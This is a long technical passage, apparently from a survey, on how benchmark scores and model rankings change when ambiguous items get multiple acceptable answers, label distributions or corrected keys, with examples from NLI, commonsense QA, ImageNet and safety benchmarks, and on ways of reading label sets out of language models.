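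Random guessing scores lower on exact match. Three labels can form seven non-empty sets, so a random choice among them is right 1/7 of the time, or 14.3%. Group exact match on an ambiguous item with two rewrites requires the right set for the item and both rewrites, which random guessing achieves about 0.3% of the time.

The usual correction rescales a score so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

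corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

On the four items, a gold-label accuracy of 75% becomes 0.63, while an any-match accuracy of 75% becomes only 0.50.

The corrected score depends on the floor, and a sensible floor is the best score that any simple strategy achieves. Random guessing is often too low a standard. About 65% of AmbiEnt items have a single label, so picking one label at random for each item would get the exact set for about 22% of items, well above the 14.3% that Liu and colleagues use as their baseline. Their best result of 43.6% becomes 0.34 after correction with their floor and 0.28 with the higher one. The classifier that scored 15.8% is above their floor but below the higher one. For F1, listing all three labels for every item does better than random guessing. On the four items it gets 0.65, while a random choice among the seven sets would average about 0.50.

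Liu and colleagues compare their 43.6% with the 89.7% rate at which crowdworkers confirmed the linguists' answers. This gap overstates how far the classifiers are behind people, because the crowdworkers saw the readings written out, while the classifiers had to work from the original sentences.

Partial knowledge is harder to correct for than blind guessing. In an ordinary multiple-choice test, a model can often find the answer by ruling out weak options. To study this, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, pooled the options of several questions about the same text into one list and asked models to assign an answer to each question. With five questions of four options each, pooling reduced the chance of guessing all five right from about one in a thousand to about one in two million. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, the strongest model lost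 3 percentage points of accuracy and the weakest lost 24. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Google's Gemma 3 12B on the original questions but lower on the pooled ones.

Any-match accuracy rewards elimination even more than gold-label scoring does. Suppose a model can rule out contradiction for the seminar item but can't distinguish between the other two labels. Its guess is right half the time under gold-label scoring but always right under any-match scoring, which accepts both labels. Subtracting the same floor from every model's score doesn't remove this advantage, because models differ in how much they can rule out.

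### Scores for whole distributions

Some evaluations ask a model for the share of people who would choose each label. Let h be the human share for a label and m the model's share. Three common scores measure the distance between the two distributions:

- L1 distance = Σ |h − m|
- Brier score = Σ (h − m)²
- Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) = ½ Σ h log₂(h/k) + ½ Σ m log₂(m/k), where k = (h + m)/2

Each sum runs over the labels, and the result is averaged over items. Zero means the distributions are identical. With these definitions, the maximum is 2 for L1 distance and the Brier score and 1 for JSD. L1 distance, also called Manhattan distance, is the easiest to interpret, since half of it is the share of votes that would have to move to make the distributions equal. The Brier score squares the differences, so one large miss raises the score more than several small ones. The traditional Brier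 score assumes one right label, but the soft version in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) replaces that label with the share of annotators who chose each label. JSD is especially sensitive to labels that people choose but the model gives little or no probability, or the reverse.

For item A, nine crowdworkers gave five votes to neutral and four to contradiction. The three models might express their views like this:

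| Model's shares for item A | L1 distance | Brier score | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| all on neutral | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| half neutral, half contradiction | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| a third on each label | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Here, all three scores favour spreading the weight over every label above committing to the commonest one.

Cross-entropy, −Σ h log₂ m, is an older measure that developers often use to train models. *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (2024) found that it can give fairly paradoxical results, and that L1 and Euclidean distance behave more intuitively, at least with two labels. Lower cross-entropy is better, yet a model that exactly predicts an even split between two labels scores 1, while a model that gives only 60% to a label everyone chose scores 0.74. Cross-entropy also becomes infinite if even one annotator picks a label to which the model gave zero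 probability.

For these reasons, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, dropped cross-entropy from a competition on learning from disagreement. They used L1 distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale, because Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far misplaced votes have to move along the scale. In a separate part of the competition, systems had to predict each annotator's answers.

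The correlation between human and model variance measures how well a model predicts which items people will dispute. With two labels, if a share p of people answer Yes, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split and zero when everyone agrees. The score is the Pearson correlation, across items, between the human variances and the variances calculated from the model's shares. With more than two labels, researchers can correlate entropies, which also measure how spread out the answers are. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists this as one option.

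Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use small examples to show why both a correlation and a distance are necessary. Suppose 40% of people answer Yes to one item and 50% to another, and a model predicts 10% and 20%. The correlation is perfect, because the model gives the more disputed item the higher variance, but the model badly underestimates the disagreement on both. A model that predicts 20% Yes where people say 80% also gets the variance exactly right, but gets the majority answer wrong. A distance, in turn, can favor predictions that misidentify the more disputed item. If the human shares are 33% and 40%, predictions of 40% and 33% are off by 7 points on average, and predictions of 15% and 40% by 9 points. The first pair is closer, but only the second gives the more disputed item the higher variance.

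Distance scores should also be compared with simple baselines. Leonardelli and colleagues included one that ignores the text and predicts the most frequent distribution in the training data for every item. On a dataset of possibly ironic replies in nine languages, this baseline had an L1 distance of 0.518, random predictions had 0.687 and the best system had 0.422. The best system's distance was therefore 39% lower than that of random predictions, but only 19% lower than the baseline's. When the task was to predict individual annotators' labels, only one team did significantly better on this dataset than always giving the most frequent label.

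Even a perfect model cannot reach a distance of zero, because the human shares come from a limited number of people. If a population splits evenly between two labels and a model predicts that split, its expected L1 distance from the votes is about 0.27 with nine annotators and about 0.08 with 100. Distances measured on datasets with different numbers of annotators are therefore not comparable.

### Is a popular answer a correct one?

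Distribution scores draw the objection that they treat an answer's popularity as its correctness. The gun-control item shows how serious this can be. Linguists accepted entailment and contradiction, but the crowdworkers' votes were one for entailment, two for neutral and six for contradiction. Suppose one model notices only the "exactly half" reading and puts all its weight on contradiction, while another recognises both readings and gives each half:

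| Model's shares for the gun-control item | Exact match | L1 distance | Brier score | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all on contradiction | no | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| half entailment, half contradiction | yes | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The model that misses a reading does better on all three distances. The other model could improve its distances by moving some probability to "neutral", an answer that neither reading supports.

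Liu and colleagues argue that when uncertainty comes from the sentence itself, a system should explain the reasons for it instead of modelling it as disagreement among people. Jiang and de Marneffe add that users often need a definite decision, such as whether a fact-checker should flag a statement. One of their items also shows how annotators may choose different labels even when they interpret a sentence the same way. In it, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. When asked whether Sir James thinks it is absurd, 63 annotators chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction, perhaps because they differed only in how sure they had to be before choosing entailment.

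A distribution score can be useful without measuring correctness, because it tests a prediction about people. Someone writing a safety notice, for example, should care whether 3% or 45% of readers will misunderstand it, but the label set is the same in both cases. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* points out that accuracy can be high for every model, and that a model's top answer alone doesn't indicate how far to trust it. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that single-label targets may teach models a confidence that ignores human ambiguity.

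This reply works for claims about predicting people, but it doesn't justify treating a low JSD as evidence that a model recognises several readings. The gun-control item shows that a model can have one without the other. Exact match and group exact match are better evidence that a model recognises several readings, provided the label sets are good. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* leaves open which kind of evaluation suits which tasks, and the answer probably depends on why the annotators differ. If they differ in taste, the share of annotators who chose each label may be all there is to predict.

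### Soft versions of F1 and weighted annotators

Some recent proposals try to combine the two approaches. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) bases new scores on fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong partly to a set. A label that 40% of annotators chose belongs to the label set to degree 0.4. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) had already extended precision and recall in this way, and found that the resulting F-score ranked systems in much the same order as an established measure of distance between distributions.

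In fuzzy set theory, the usual overlap between two degrees is the smaller of them. Putting this into the F1 formula gives

soft F1 = 2 Σ min(h, m) / (Σ h + Σ m).

If people and the model each give one answer, both sets of shares add up to 1, and the soft F1 formula reduces to 1 minus half the L1 distance. For a single item, soft F1 is then the L1 distance on a more familiar scale, so the objection about popularity applies fully to it.

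Soft F1 becomes more informative when raters can give several answers, because the shares no longer have to add up to 1. In the earlier example of a possibly toxic comment, 80% of people would accept Yes and 80% would accept No. The cautious model accepts each answer equally often and gets a soft F1 of 1. The other model accepts only Yes in 26% of its ratings and only No in the rest, and gets 0.77. With forced choices the ranking reverses, and the cautious model gets 0.52. The other model gets 1 because its shares of Yes and No match people's. The formula is the same, so what people were asked matters more here than the choice of metric. Using shares of acceptance also partly addresses the objection about popularity, because most people may accept an answer that few would choose first.

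*Semantic F1 Scores* proposes partial credit for labels that are similar to an acceptable one. This makes sense for emotions such as annoyance and anger, but it is riskier for NLI. For the wedding planned for "next December", neutral is wrong on either reading, yet a model that chose it would get partial credit if neutral were counted as close to both entailment and contradiction.

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, consider a different situation, in which people rate AI systems' responses as, say, incorrect, partly correct or correct, and disagree. Their method estimates how often each annotator gives each rating at each true level of quality. It then calculates the probability of every level and awards the expected credit:

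credit = Σ (probability of level × value of level).

Suppose a response is equally likely to be correct or incorrect before anyone rates it. An annotator who is right 90% of the time rates it correct, and two who are each right 60% of the time rate it incorrect. A majority vote gives the response 0, but its expected credit is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, because the more reliable annotator's rating outweighs the other two.

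The aim is to rank systems in a way that doesn't depend on which annotators rated them. Bonagiri and colleagues measure this by ranking the systems with a random subset of annotators and correlating that ranking with the one from all annotators. Majority votes are fragile by this measure because removing one annotator can reverse a 3–2 decision. The new method's rankings become stable as the number of items grows, if its assumptions hold.

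One of those assumptions is that every response has a single true level of quality. A credit of 0.8 therefore represents uncertainty about which rating is right, and the method cannot record that two ratings are both right. If most annotators were American and a Dutch annotator read "Cheesehead" as a slur, the method would probably treat the Dutch annotator as someone who makes unusual mistakes.

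## How scores and rankings change when other answers count

Researchers can fix a disputed answer key by replacing the gold label, adding other acceptable answers, or removing the item. These changes affect scores differently, but some studies combine them and report a single corrected score.

Three MNLI items show the difference. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, list them with the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators and the answers of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta:

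| Item | Votes | Original gold label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| You could annex Cuba, but they wouldn't like it; annexing Cuba is a great idea | 69 contradiction, 31 neutral | contradiction | neutral |
| I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's; I thought I would like working on Liddy's the best | 66 entailment, 32 neutral, 2 contradiction | neutral | entailment |
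| "Sorry but that's how it is"; that's how it is, and there are no apologies about it | 48 entailment, 40 contradiction, 12 neutral | contradiction | contradiction |

The model gets only the third item right under the original gold labels. Under the annotators' majority labels, it gets only the second right, so its score is still one out of three. If every label with at least 20 votes is acceptable, all three answers are right. Removing the items as too disputed would leave no answers to score.

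As long as all the items stay in the test,

new score = old score + share of items where the model gains credit − share where it loses credit.

Replacing labels can raise or lower a score, while adding answers can only raise it, partly by making guessing easier. The rise can't exceed the share of items that gain an answer, so if that share is 10%, two models that were more than 10 points apart cannot change places. Removing items changes a model's score by r(q − p), where r is the share of items removed, p is the model's accuracy on those items, and q is its accuracy on the rest.

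### Replacing labels with the majority of a larger panel

Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, which are trained only to predict text: three Llama models and three from Mistral. They scored each model on the ChaosNLI items twice, first against the original gold labels and then against the majority label from the 100 later votes. The majority label differed from the original label for 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. It differed for 11% of the items in the third part of ChaosNLI, where the task is to pick the more plausible of two explanations.

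| Model | MNLI, original label | MNLI, new majority | SNLI, original label | SNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |

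The paper reports that the MNLI average rises from 50.9% to 55.9%, but the six models it lists average 55.9% before the change and 60.0% after it, a rise of about four points rather than five. The SNLI average moves by less than a point.

The change in score varies widely around the average from model to model. All of it comes from the 32% of MNLI items with a new label, since the two answer keys agree on the rest. Llama 3.1 70B gained almost 10 points overall, so it must have given the new label on those items about 31 percentage points more often than the old one. Mixtral 8x7B gave the old label about 8 percentage points more often than the new one.

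The order of the models changes little. On MNLI, two pairs of adjacent models swap places, and on SNLI the order stays the same. One of the swaps puts Llama 3.1 70B ahead of Mixtral 8x22B by half a point, or about eight of the 1,599 items.

The three largest models gained the most on MNLI, and the gap between the smallest and largest Llama grew from 14.6 to 18.7 points. It would be easy to read this as a sign that larger models are more sensitive to ambiguity. But this is still single-label scoring, which doesn't test whether a model notices a second reading. What the result does suggest is that the larger models' single answers agree better with a panel of 100 people than with the original five. (Madaan and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with the full distribution of votes, which is a separate question.)

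Nor does the 32% apply to MNLI as a whole, since ChaosNLI contains only items with the narrowest original majorities.

Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the 405B model's errors on MNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one. They conclude that most of this model's "mistakes" on the dataset are cases where people may disagree too. This is plausible, but anyone who looks for a second interpretation of an MNLI item will probably find one. The third item above is as disputed as the other two, yet the model's answer was scored as correct. Reading a sample of correct answers in the same way would show how much more common ambiguity is among the errors.

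### Removing questions without a clear answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) did make such a comparison in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. They took 125 questions from each of two benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. They showed people one question with one answer at a time and asked how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer, for a total of 5,000 ratings, and no one saw two answers to the same question.

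In one question, Ash "redeemed themselves" by retaking a test they had failed, and the task is to say how Ash will feel. "Proud" had the highest average rating, at 4.8, compared with 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished", but it is not the gold answer. In each benchmark, the top-rated answer differed from the gold answer in 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%).

The gold answer isn't necessarily wrong on the 22.4% of questions where another answer was rated higher. The top-rated answer scored only about 0.1 points higher than the gold answer on average across all questions, or about half a point higher where the two differ. With five raters per answer, a half-point gap can easily be chance. When other annotators saw all the options together and chose the best one, their majority choice matched the gold answer more than 87% of the time.

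The ratings are more convincing as a way to find questions worth checking. Palta and colleagues examined all 56 flagged questions and 56 others. Most of the flagged questions had a problem, usually ambiguity or an answer that did not fit the question, while the vast majority of the others had no prominent problem.

They then compared nine language models on the two groups, using the original gold answers. On Social IQa, the models averaged 53.8% on the flagged questions and 84.1% on the rest. The flagged questions make up 22.4% of the total, so removing them raises the overall average by 6.8 points, from 77.3% to 84.1%. On CommonsenseQA, the average rises from 78.3% to 82.8%. People's scores rise by about five points on both datasets.

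Again, the ranking hardly changes. On Social IQa, removing the flagged questions breaks a tie for first place between Yi 34B and Yi 9B, two models from the Chinese company 01.AI, and leaves the other seven models in the same order. On CommonsenseQA, OpenAI's GPT-4 overtakes Yi 34B, but by only one question. The models compare very differently on the flagged questions alone. On those from Social IQa, Yi 9B agrees with the gold answer 73% of the time and GPT-4 only 54%. The full benchmark has too few flagged questions to outweigh the clear ones.

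Removal can affect a large share of reading-comprehension questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks, including 250 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets. They gave every question to several language models and inspected the questions that at least one model got wrong. Of the 750 reading questions, they removed 193 and corrected the answers to 16. They criticise, for example, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had made by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question.

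Vendrow and colleagues dealt with ambiguous questions mostly by removing them. They also expanded the lists of correct answers by hand for the questions they kept. But a typical problem with these datasets is that a model writes "five" where the key has "5", which is another wording of the same answer rather than an answer to another reading of the question.

They attribute 91%, 82% and 77% of the models' errors on the three original datasets to faults in the benchmark. On the dataset with the 82% figure, the average model made 56.2 errors on the original 250 questions and 9.9 on the remaining 164, so the error rate fell from 22% to 6%. The method is somewhat one-sided because nobody inspected the questions that every model got right, so an ambiguous question stays in if all the models happen to choose the reading in the answer key.

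Removing faulty questions can also make real differences between models easier to see. On those 164 questions, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three errors each, while OpenAI's o3-mini made 35. In the original dataset, faulty questions accounted for an average of more than 46 errors per model, which would have obscured much of that difference.

### Adding the answers to other readings

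The alternative is to keep an ambiguous question and accept the answer to each of its readings. AmbigQA, an influential dataset from 2020, does this with questions that people had typed into Google. According to *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a rater first decides whether a question is ambiguous. If it is, annotators write unambiguous versions, each with its own answer. For "Where does the new fallout game take place?", one version names the game as Fallout 76, and its answer is Appalachia. The raters found more than half of the questions underspecified.

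In these answer sets, as in the linguists' rewrites in AmbiEnt, every accepted answer belongs to a particular reading, so a researcher can check whether a model's answer fits the model's interpretation of the question. Cole and colleagues asked Google's PaLM model to write an interpretation of each question before answering it, and scored the answers in two ways. The lenient rule accepts the answer to any listed reading. The strict rule accepts only the answer to the listed reading that shares the most words with the model's own interpretation. They also used SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them.

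| Questions | Any reading's answer | Closest reading's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| SituatedQA, time | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| SituatedQA, place | 35.6% | 29.0% |

About 6% of the answers that the lenient rule accepts on AmbigQA fail the strict rule, as do more than 18% on SituatedQA. In those cases, PaLM seems to have stated one interpretation of the question and answered another. Some of the failures may be artefacts, since shared words are a crude way to match interpretations. But the lenient rule would give full credit to a model that says it is answering for 2018 and then gives the 2022 answer, which a user would call a mistake.

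This experiment tests only one model, so it can't show whether the ranking of models would change. It does compare three ways of estimating the model's confidence. Cole and colleagues write that the strict rule doesn't change the order of these methods. That is true of how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones, but not of every measure. One method samples ten answers and counts how many match the model's main answer. Under the lenient rule, it lets PaLM answer 13.5% of the time questions at 80% accuracy, the best result of the three. Under the strict rule the figure is 2.4%, the worst of the three, although the other two are only slightly higher.

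### Extra credit or a corrected key

The largest experiments on added answers use photographs, and they cover far more models than the language studies. ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, gives each photo one of 1,000 labels, although many photos show several objects. If a photo shows a laptop on a desk, both labels are true at once, so it isn't ambiguous in the way that "are married" is, but the scoring problem is the same.

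In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that the classifier CLIP got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and other researchers had relabelled those by drawing a box around every noticeable object. Of the relabelled images, 32% show none of the objects that ImageNet-Hard accepts as answers.

Guo used the new labels in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts both the old and new labels, which raises the score of the best of 103 classifiers from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only what the relabelling found in the image, and leaves out images that contain none of the 1,000 classes. On that smaller set, the same classifier's score rises from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain within the margin of error.

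The gain is so small because the added and lost credit nearly cancel out. The classifier gets credit for 26% of its former errors, which adds about 9.3 points. But it loses credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had named something that isn't in the picture, which subtracts about 8.4 points. Lenient scoring counts only the added credit.

On the 697 images that contain none of the 1,000 classes, a good classifier still predicted the old, incorrect label 51% of the time. A likely reason is that it was trained on ImageNet's training labels, which have similar faults.

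Strict scoring is the better estimate of what the classifier recognises, as long as the new labels are right. They may not always be, since two independent relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is correct for only 86% of the images. Likewise, adding answers to a faulty key for a language task overstates how good models are, because the key's wrong answers still count.

The rankings are much more stable than the scores. Guo measures ranking stability with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. τ is 0.95 for lenient scoring and 0.93 for strict scoring, so about 2.5% and 3.5% of the 5,253 pairs reverse. Under strict scoring, no model in the top ten moves by more than two places.

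Removing images had a larger effect in the same study. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 for which both relabellings confirmed the original label and found nothing else in the picture. The average accuracy of 36 other classifiers doubled from 22% to 44%, τ was 0.85, and one classifier moved eight places. A stricter selection left only 41 images, and τ fell to 0.72 and the largest move was 13 places. Each of those images is worth 2.4 points, so many of these moves must be due to chance, which has more effect on a ranking when the test is shorter.

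Correction matters most for benchmarks built from items that models fail. In the ImageNet validation set, 11% of all images have a wrong label, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong. People also disagree more often about the answers to questions that models fail. VQA v2 contains questions about images, with ten human answers each. Fewer than half of the people gave the official answer on 19% of all questions, compared with 66% of the questions that all six of the models Guo tested got wrong.

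### When some models have learned the old answer key

Rankings are more likely to change when the models have learned from different sources. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images, allowing several labels per image. They then compared classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, models trained to match images with captions from the web, and multimodal language models (chatbots that accept images). They counted an answer as right if it matched any of the new labels.

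| Model | Kind | Original labels | New labels | Images whose one true label differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 88.2% | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | image and caption | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | multimodal language model | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
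| InternVL3.5 | multimodal language model | 64.3% | 72.6% | 39.0% |

The five multimodal language models in the study gained between 6.0 and 10.8 points, while the classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.3. The gap between GPT-4o and the leader, EVA-02, shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points, but the same two classifiers stayed at the top and the multimodal language models kept the last five places. The rankings changed in the middle, where the scores were close. Two caption-based models passed one of the ImageNet classifiers, which dropped from third to fifth.

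The last column covers the 1,894 images that show one ImageNet object, but not the one in the original label. The ranking is nearly reversed on these images, with multimodal language models in the first four places and EVA-02 twelfth out of thirteen. Classifiers that have learned ImageNet's labeling patterns repeat its mistakes, which counted as correct under the original labels but are wrong under the new ones. These images are only 6% of the total, so they narrow the overall gap but don't close it.

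Two details of the method affect the size of the gains. The annotators found no suitable label for 4.3% of the images, and Kisel and colleagues count every answer to those as correct. This helps the weaker models most, because more of their answers had been marked wrong. It has little effect on the comparison between EVA-02 and GPT-4o, since EVA-02 leads by 8.0 points under the new labels when these images are excluded. The annotators also saw the top 20 predictions of other models, which may have made them more likely to accept labels that models tend to suggest.

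Language benchmarks could have the same problem, since a model trained on majority labels learns to predict which answer most annotators chose. Accepting both defensible answers would remove that model's advantage over models without that training.

### What makes the order change

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) shows how far rankings on AI safety tests can move when disputed outcomes are common. The researchers ran 26 small language models on tests that mostly consist of harmful requests. A larger model scored each reply 1 if it was safe, 0 if it was harmful and 0.5 if it was ambiguous. The ambiguity was in the replies, often because they were too garbled or irrelevant to classify, rather than in the questions. But the study raises the same problem of how much credit to give when the right verdict is unclear.

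Suppose that model A safely refuses 40% of the requests and gives ambiguous replies to the other 60%. Model B refuses 60% and complies with the rest. Their scores depend on the credit for an ambiguous reply:

| Treatment of ambiguous replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| no credit | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| half credit | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| full credit | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| removed | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The replies are the same in every row, but model B is safer if an ambiguous reply earns less than a third of a point, and model A is safer if it earns more.

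Shaik and colleagues recalculated the real rankings with several such rules. On HarmBench, where the judge found 55% of the replies ambiguous, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places, out of 16 models. On Simple Safety Tests, which has short and obviously unsafe requests, only 6% of the replies were ambiguous and the average difference was 0.75 places. The average difference on HarmBench was 4.5 places when the judge was Llama 3.1 405B instead of GPT-4o.

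Rankings can also change because the new score measures a different ability, such as finding every label instead of just one. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) had 315 classifiers predict as many labels as each image has. One classifier ranked tenth on collages of cropped objects, up from 81st by ordinary accuracy. The collages differ from the original photos, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from the scoring and how much from the images.

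The same study shows that a comparison between two datasets can depend on the answer key. About 48% of the images in ImageNetV2, a later replication of ImageNet, have several valid labels, against 16% in the original. Classifiers score 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original, and researchers had taken this as a sign that the classifiers generalise poorly. When Anzaku and colleagues accepted any valid label, the gap fell to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of the classifiers had a gap of less than one point.

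Absolute scores change but the ranking stays the same when a correction helps all the models about equally, or when the gaps between their scores are too large for it to reverse. This happened with the commonsense questions and for most pairs of classifiers on ImageNet-Hard. The ranking also changes when the scores were already close, when disputed items are a large part of the test, when some models have learned the old key's errors, or when the new score requires the whole label set instead of one answer.

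Very small and very large models usually score far enough apart that changing the accepted answers doesn't reverse their order, but it can change the size of the gap. On the MNLI items, choosing a different gold label increased the largest Llama's lead over the smallest by more than a quarter.

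## How a set of labels is drawn out of a language model

To score a model against label sets or distributions, researchers first need a set of labels or a share for each label from the model. A language model produces neither directly. It calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and writes its answer one token at a time. The method for turning this into labels, or readout, affects how sensitive to ambiguity a model appears to be. Four readouts are common:

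| Readout | What the model receives | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Label-token probabilities | an item and a request for one label | a probability for each label, before the model writes anything |
| Written list | an item and a request for every label that applies | a label set |
| Repeated sampling | the same request for one label, many times | the share of answers for each label |
| Stated shares | a request to estimate how many people would choose each label | percentages, written as text |

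### Label-token probabilities must sum to one

Just before the model answers, every token has a raw score, s. Researchers keep the scores of the tokens that stand for the labels, such as A, B and C, and convert them to probabilities:

p(label) = exp(s of that label) / Σ exp(s), summed over the labels.

Researchers can accept every label to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold, such as 20%. This takes little compute because the model needs to process each item only once.

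The formula makes the probabilities sum to one, since only one token can come next. That suits questions with one right answer, but it cannot represent full acceptance of two labels. Compare three models that judge whether John and Anna, who "are married", are not a couple:

| Model's view | Support for entailment, neutral and contradiction, judged separately | Label-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
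| neutral and contradiction are both right | 0%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| one of those two is right, but it is unclear which | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| all three are right | 100%, 100%, 100% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The two models assign identical probabilities, the first because it has detected the ambiguity and the second because it is uncertain. The threshold also becomes harder to meet as more labels apply. If a tweet expresses four emotions and the model divides all its probability equally among them, each gets 25%, so a 30% threshold would return none of them.

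A threshold can also exclude an acceptable label that scores slightly lower than another. If neutral scores 2 points higher than contradiction, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and a 20% threshold excludes contradiction. Researchers can flatten the probabilities by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, so the set includes both labels.

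The percentages depend on the formula used to convert the raw scores. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided each raw score by the sum of the scores. Scores of 20, 18 and 14 then become 38%, 35% and 27%, whereas the usual formula gives 88%, 12% and 0.2%. A drawback of simple division is that adding the same number to every score changes the percentages but not what the model would write. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their main analysis with the usual formula, but a label set based on a threshold could easily differ between the two formulas.

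Label probabilities can also be hard to obtain in practice. Many companies reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) points out, and a label several tokens long has no single probability to read. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write, especially where a model may refuse to answer.

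One remedy is to make the options mutually exclusive. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding "Maybe" to a Yes-or-No question and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. For NLI, this would mean offering all seven possible label sets as options. The probabilities would still sum to one, which is now appropriate because only one of the seven sets can be correct.

### A written list comes out one label at a time

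Asking for a list avoids the threshold, and the model can name two labels without dividing probability between them. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examines how models produce such lists. The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in base versions and versions post-trained to follow instructions. They used four datasets. Two cover emotions, one in tweets and the other in online comments. A third covers moral concerns such as care and loyalty, and in the fourth the model has to list the objects in a box after a series of moves. Each prompt included ten worked examples. Whenever a model was about to write a label, the researchers recorded the probability of every label.

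At each step, the models tended to concentrate probability on one label. On the tweets, the top label's probability was most often around 40% for the 8B base model, but clustered closer to 100% for larger and post-trained models. After writing that label, the model concentrated probability on another, often one whose probability had been near zero at the previous step.

Suppose the model gives anger 97%, sadness 2% and disgust 1% at the first step, then disgust 95% and sadness 5% at the second. The written list is anger and disgust. A 20% threshold at the first step would return only anger, and ranking the labels by their first-step probabilities would wrongly put sadness second.

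Ma and colleagues measured how often this ranking is right. When a model went on to write another label, the second most probable label at the first step was the next one written in the following share of cases:

| Data | 8B base | 70B base | 8B post-trained | 70B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in tweets | 40.1% | 44.5% | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Emotions in comments | 50.2% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 77.3% |
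| Moral concerns | 11.8% | 12.0% | 30.7% | 57.3% |
| Objects in boxes | 57.4% | 51.6% | 57.8% | 57.9% |

The larger model is clearly better in five of the eight comparisons, about equal in two and worse in one. A separate analysis of the post-trained models left out cases where the second-ranked label never appeared in the list. In the remaining cases, the 70B model wrote that label second 65% of the time and the 8B model about 50%. The pattern was similar for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. These figures compare a model's ranking with its own later output, so they don't show that the larger model's second label is more often one that people would accept.

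On the tweets, when the model did not write the second-ranked label next, it left that label out of the list entirely in at least 78% of cases. The probabilities also barely indicated whether the model was about to stop or continue, so they are a poor guide to how many labels it will list.

Ma and colleagues conclude that models select one label at a time instead of evaluating all the labels together. For further evidence, they trained simple classifiers on a model's internal state as it generated the first label. The classifiers predicted that label well but predicted the model's later labels much less accurately.

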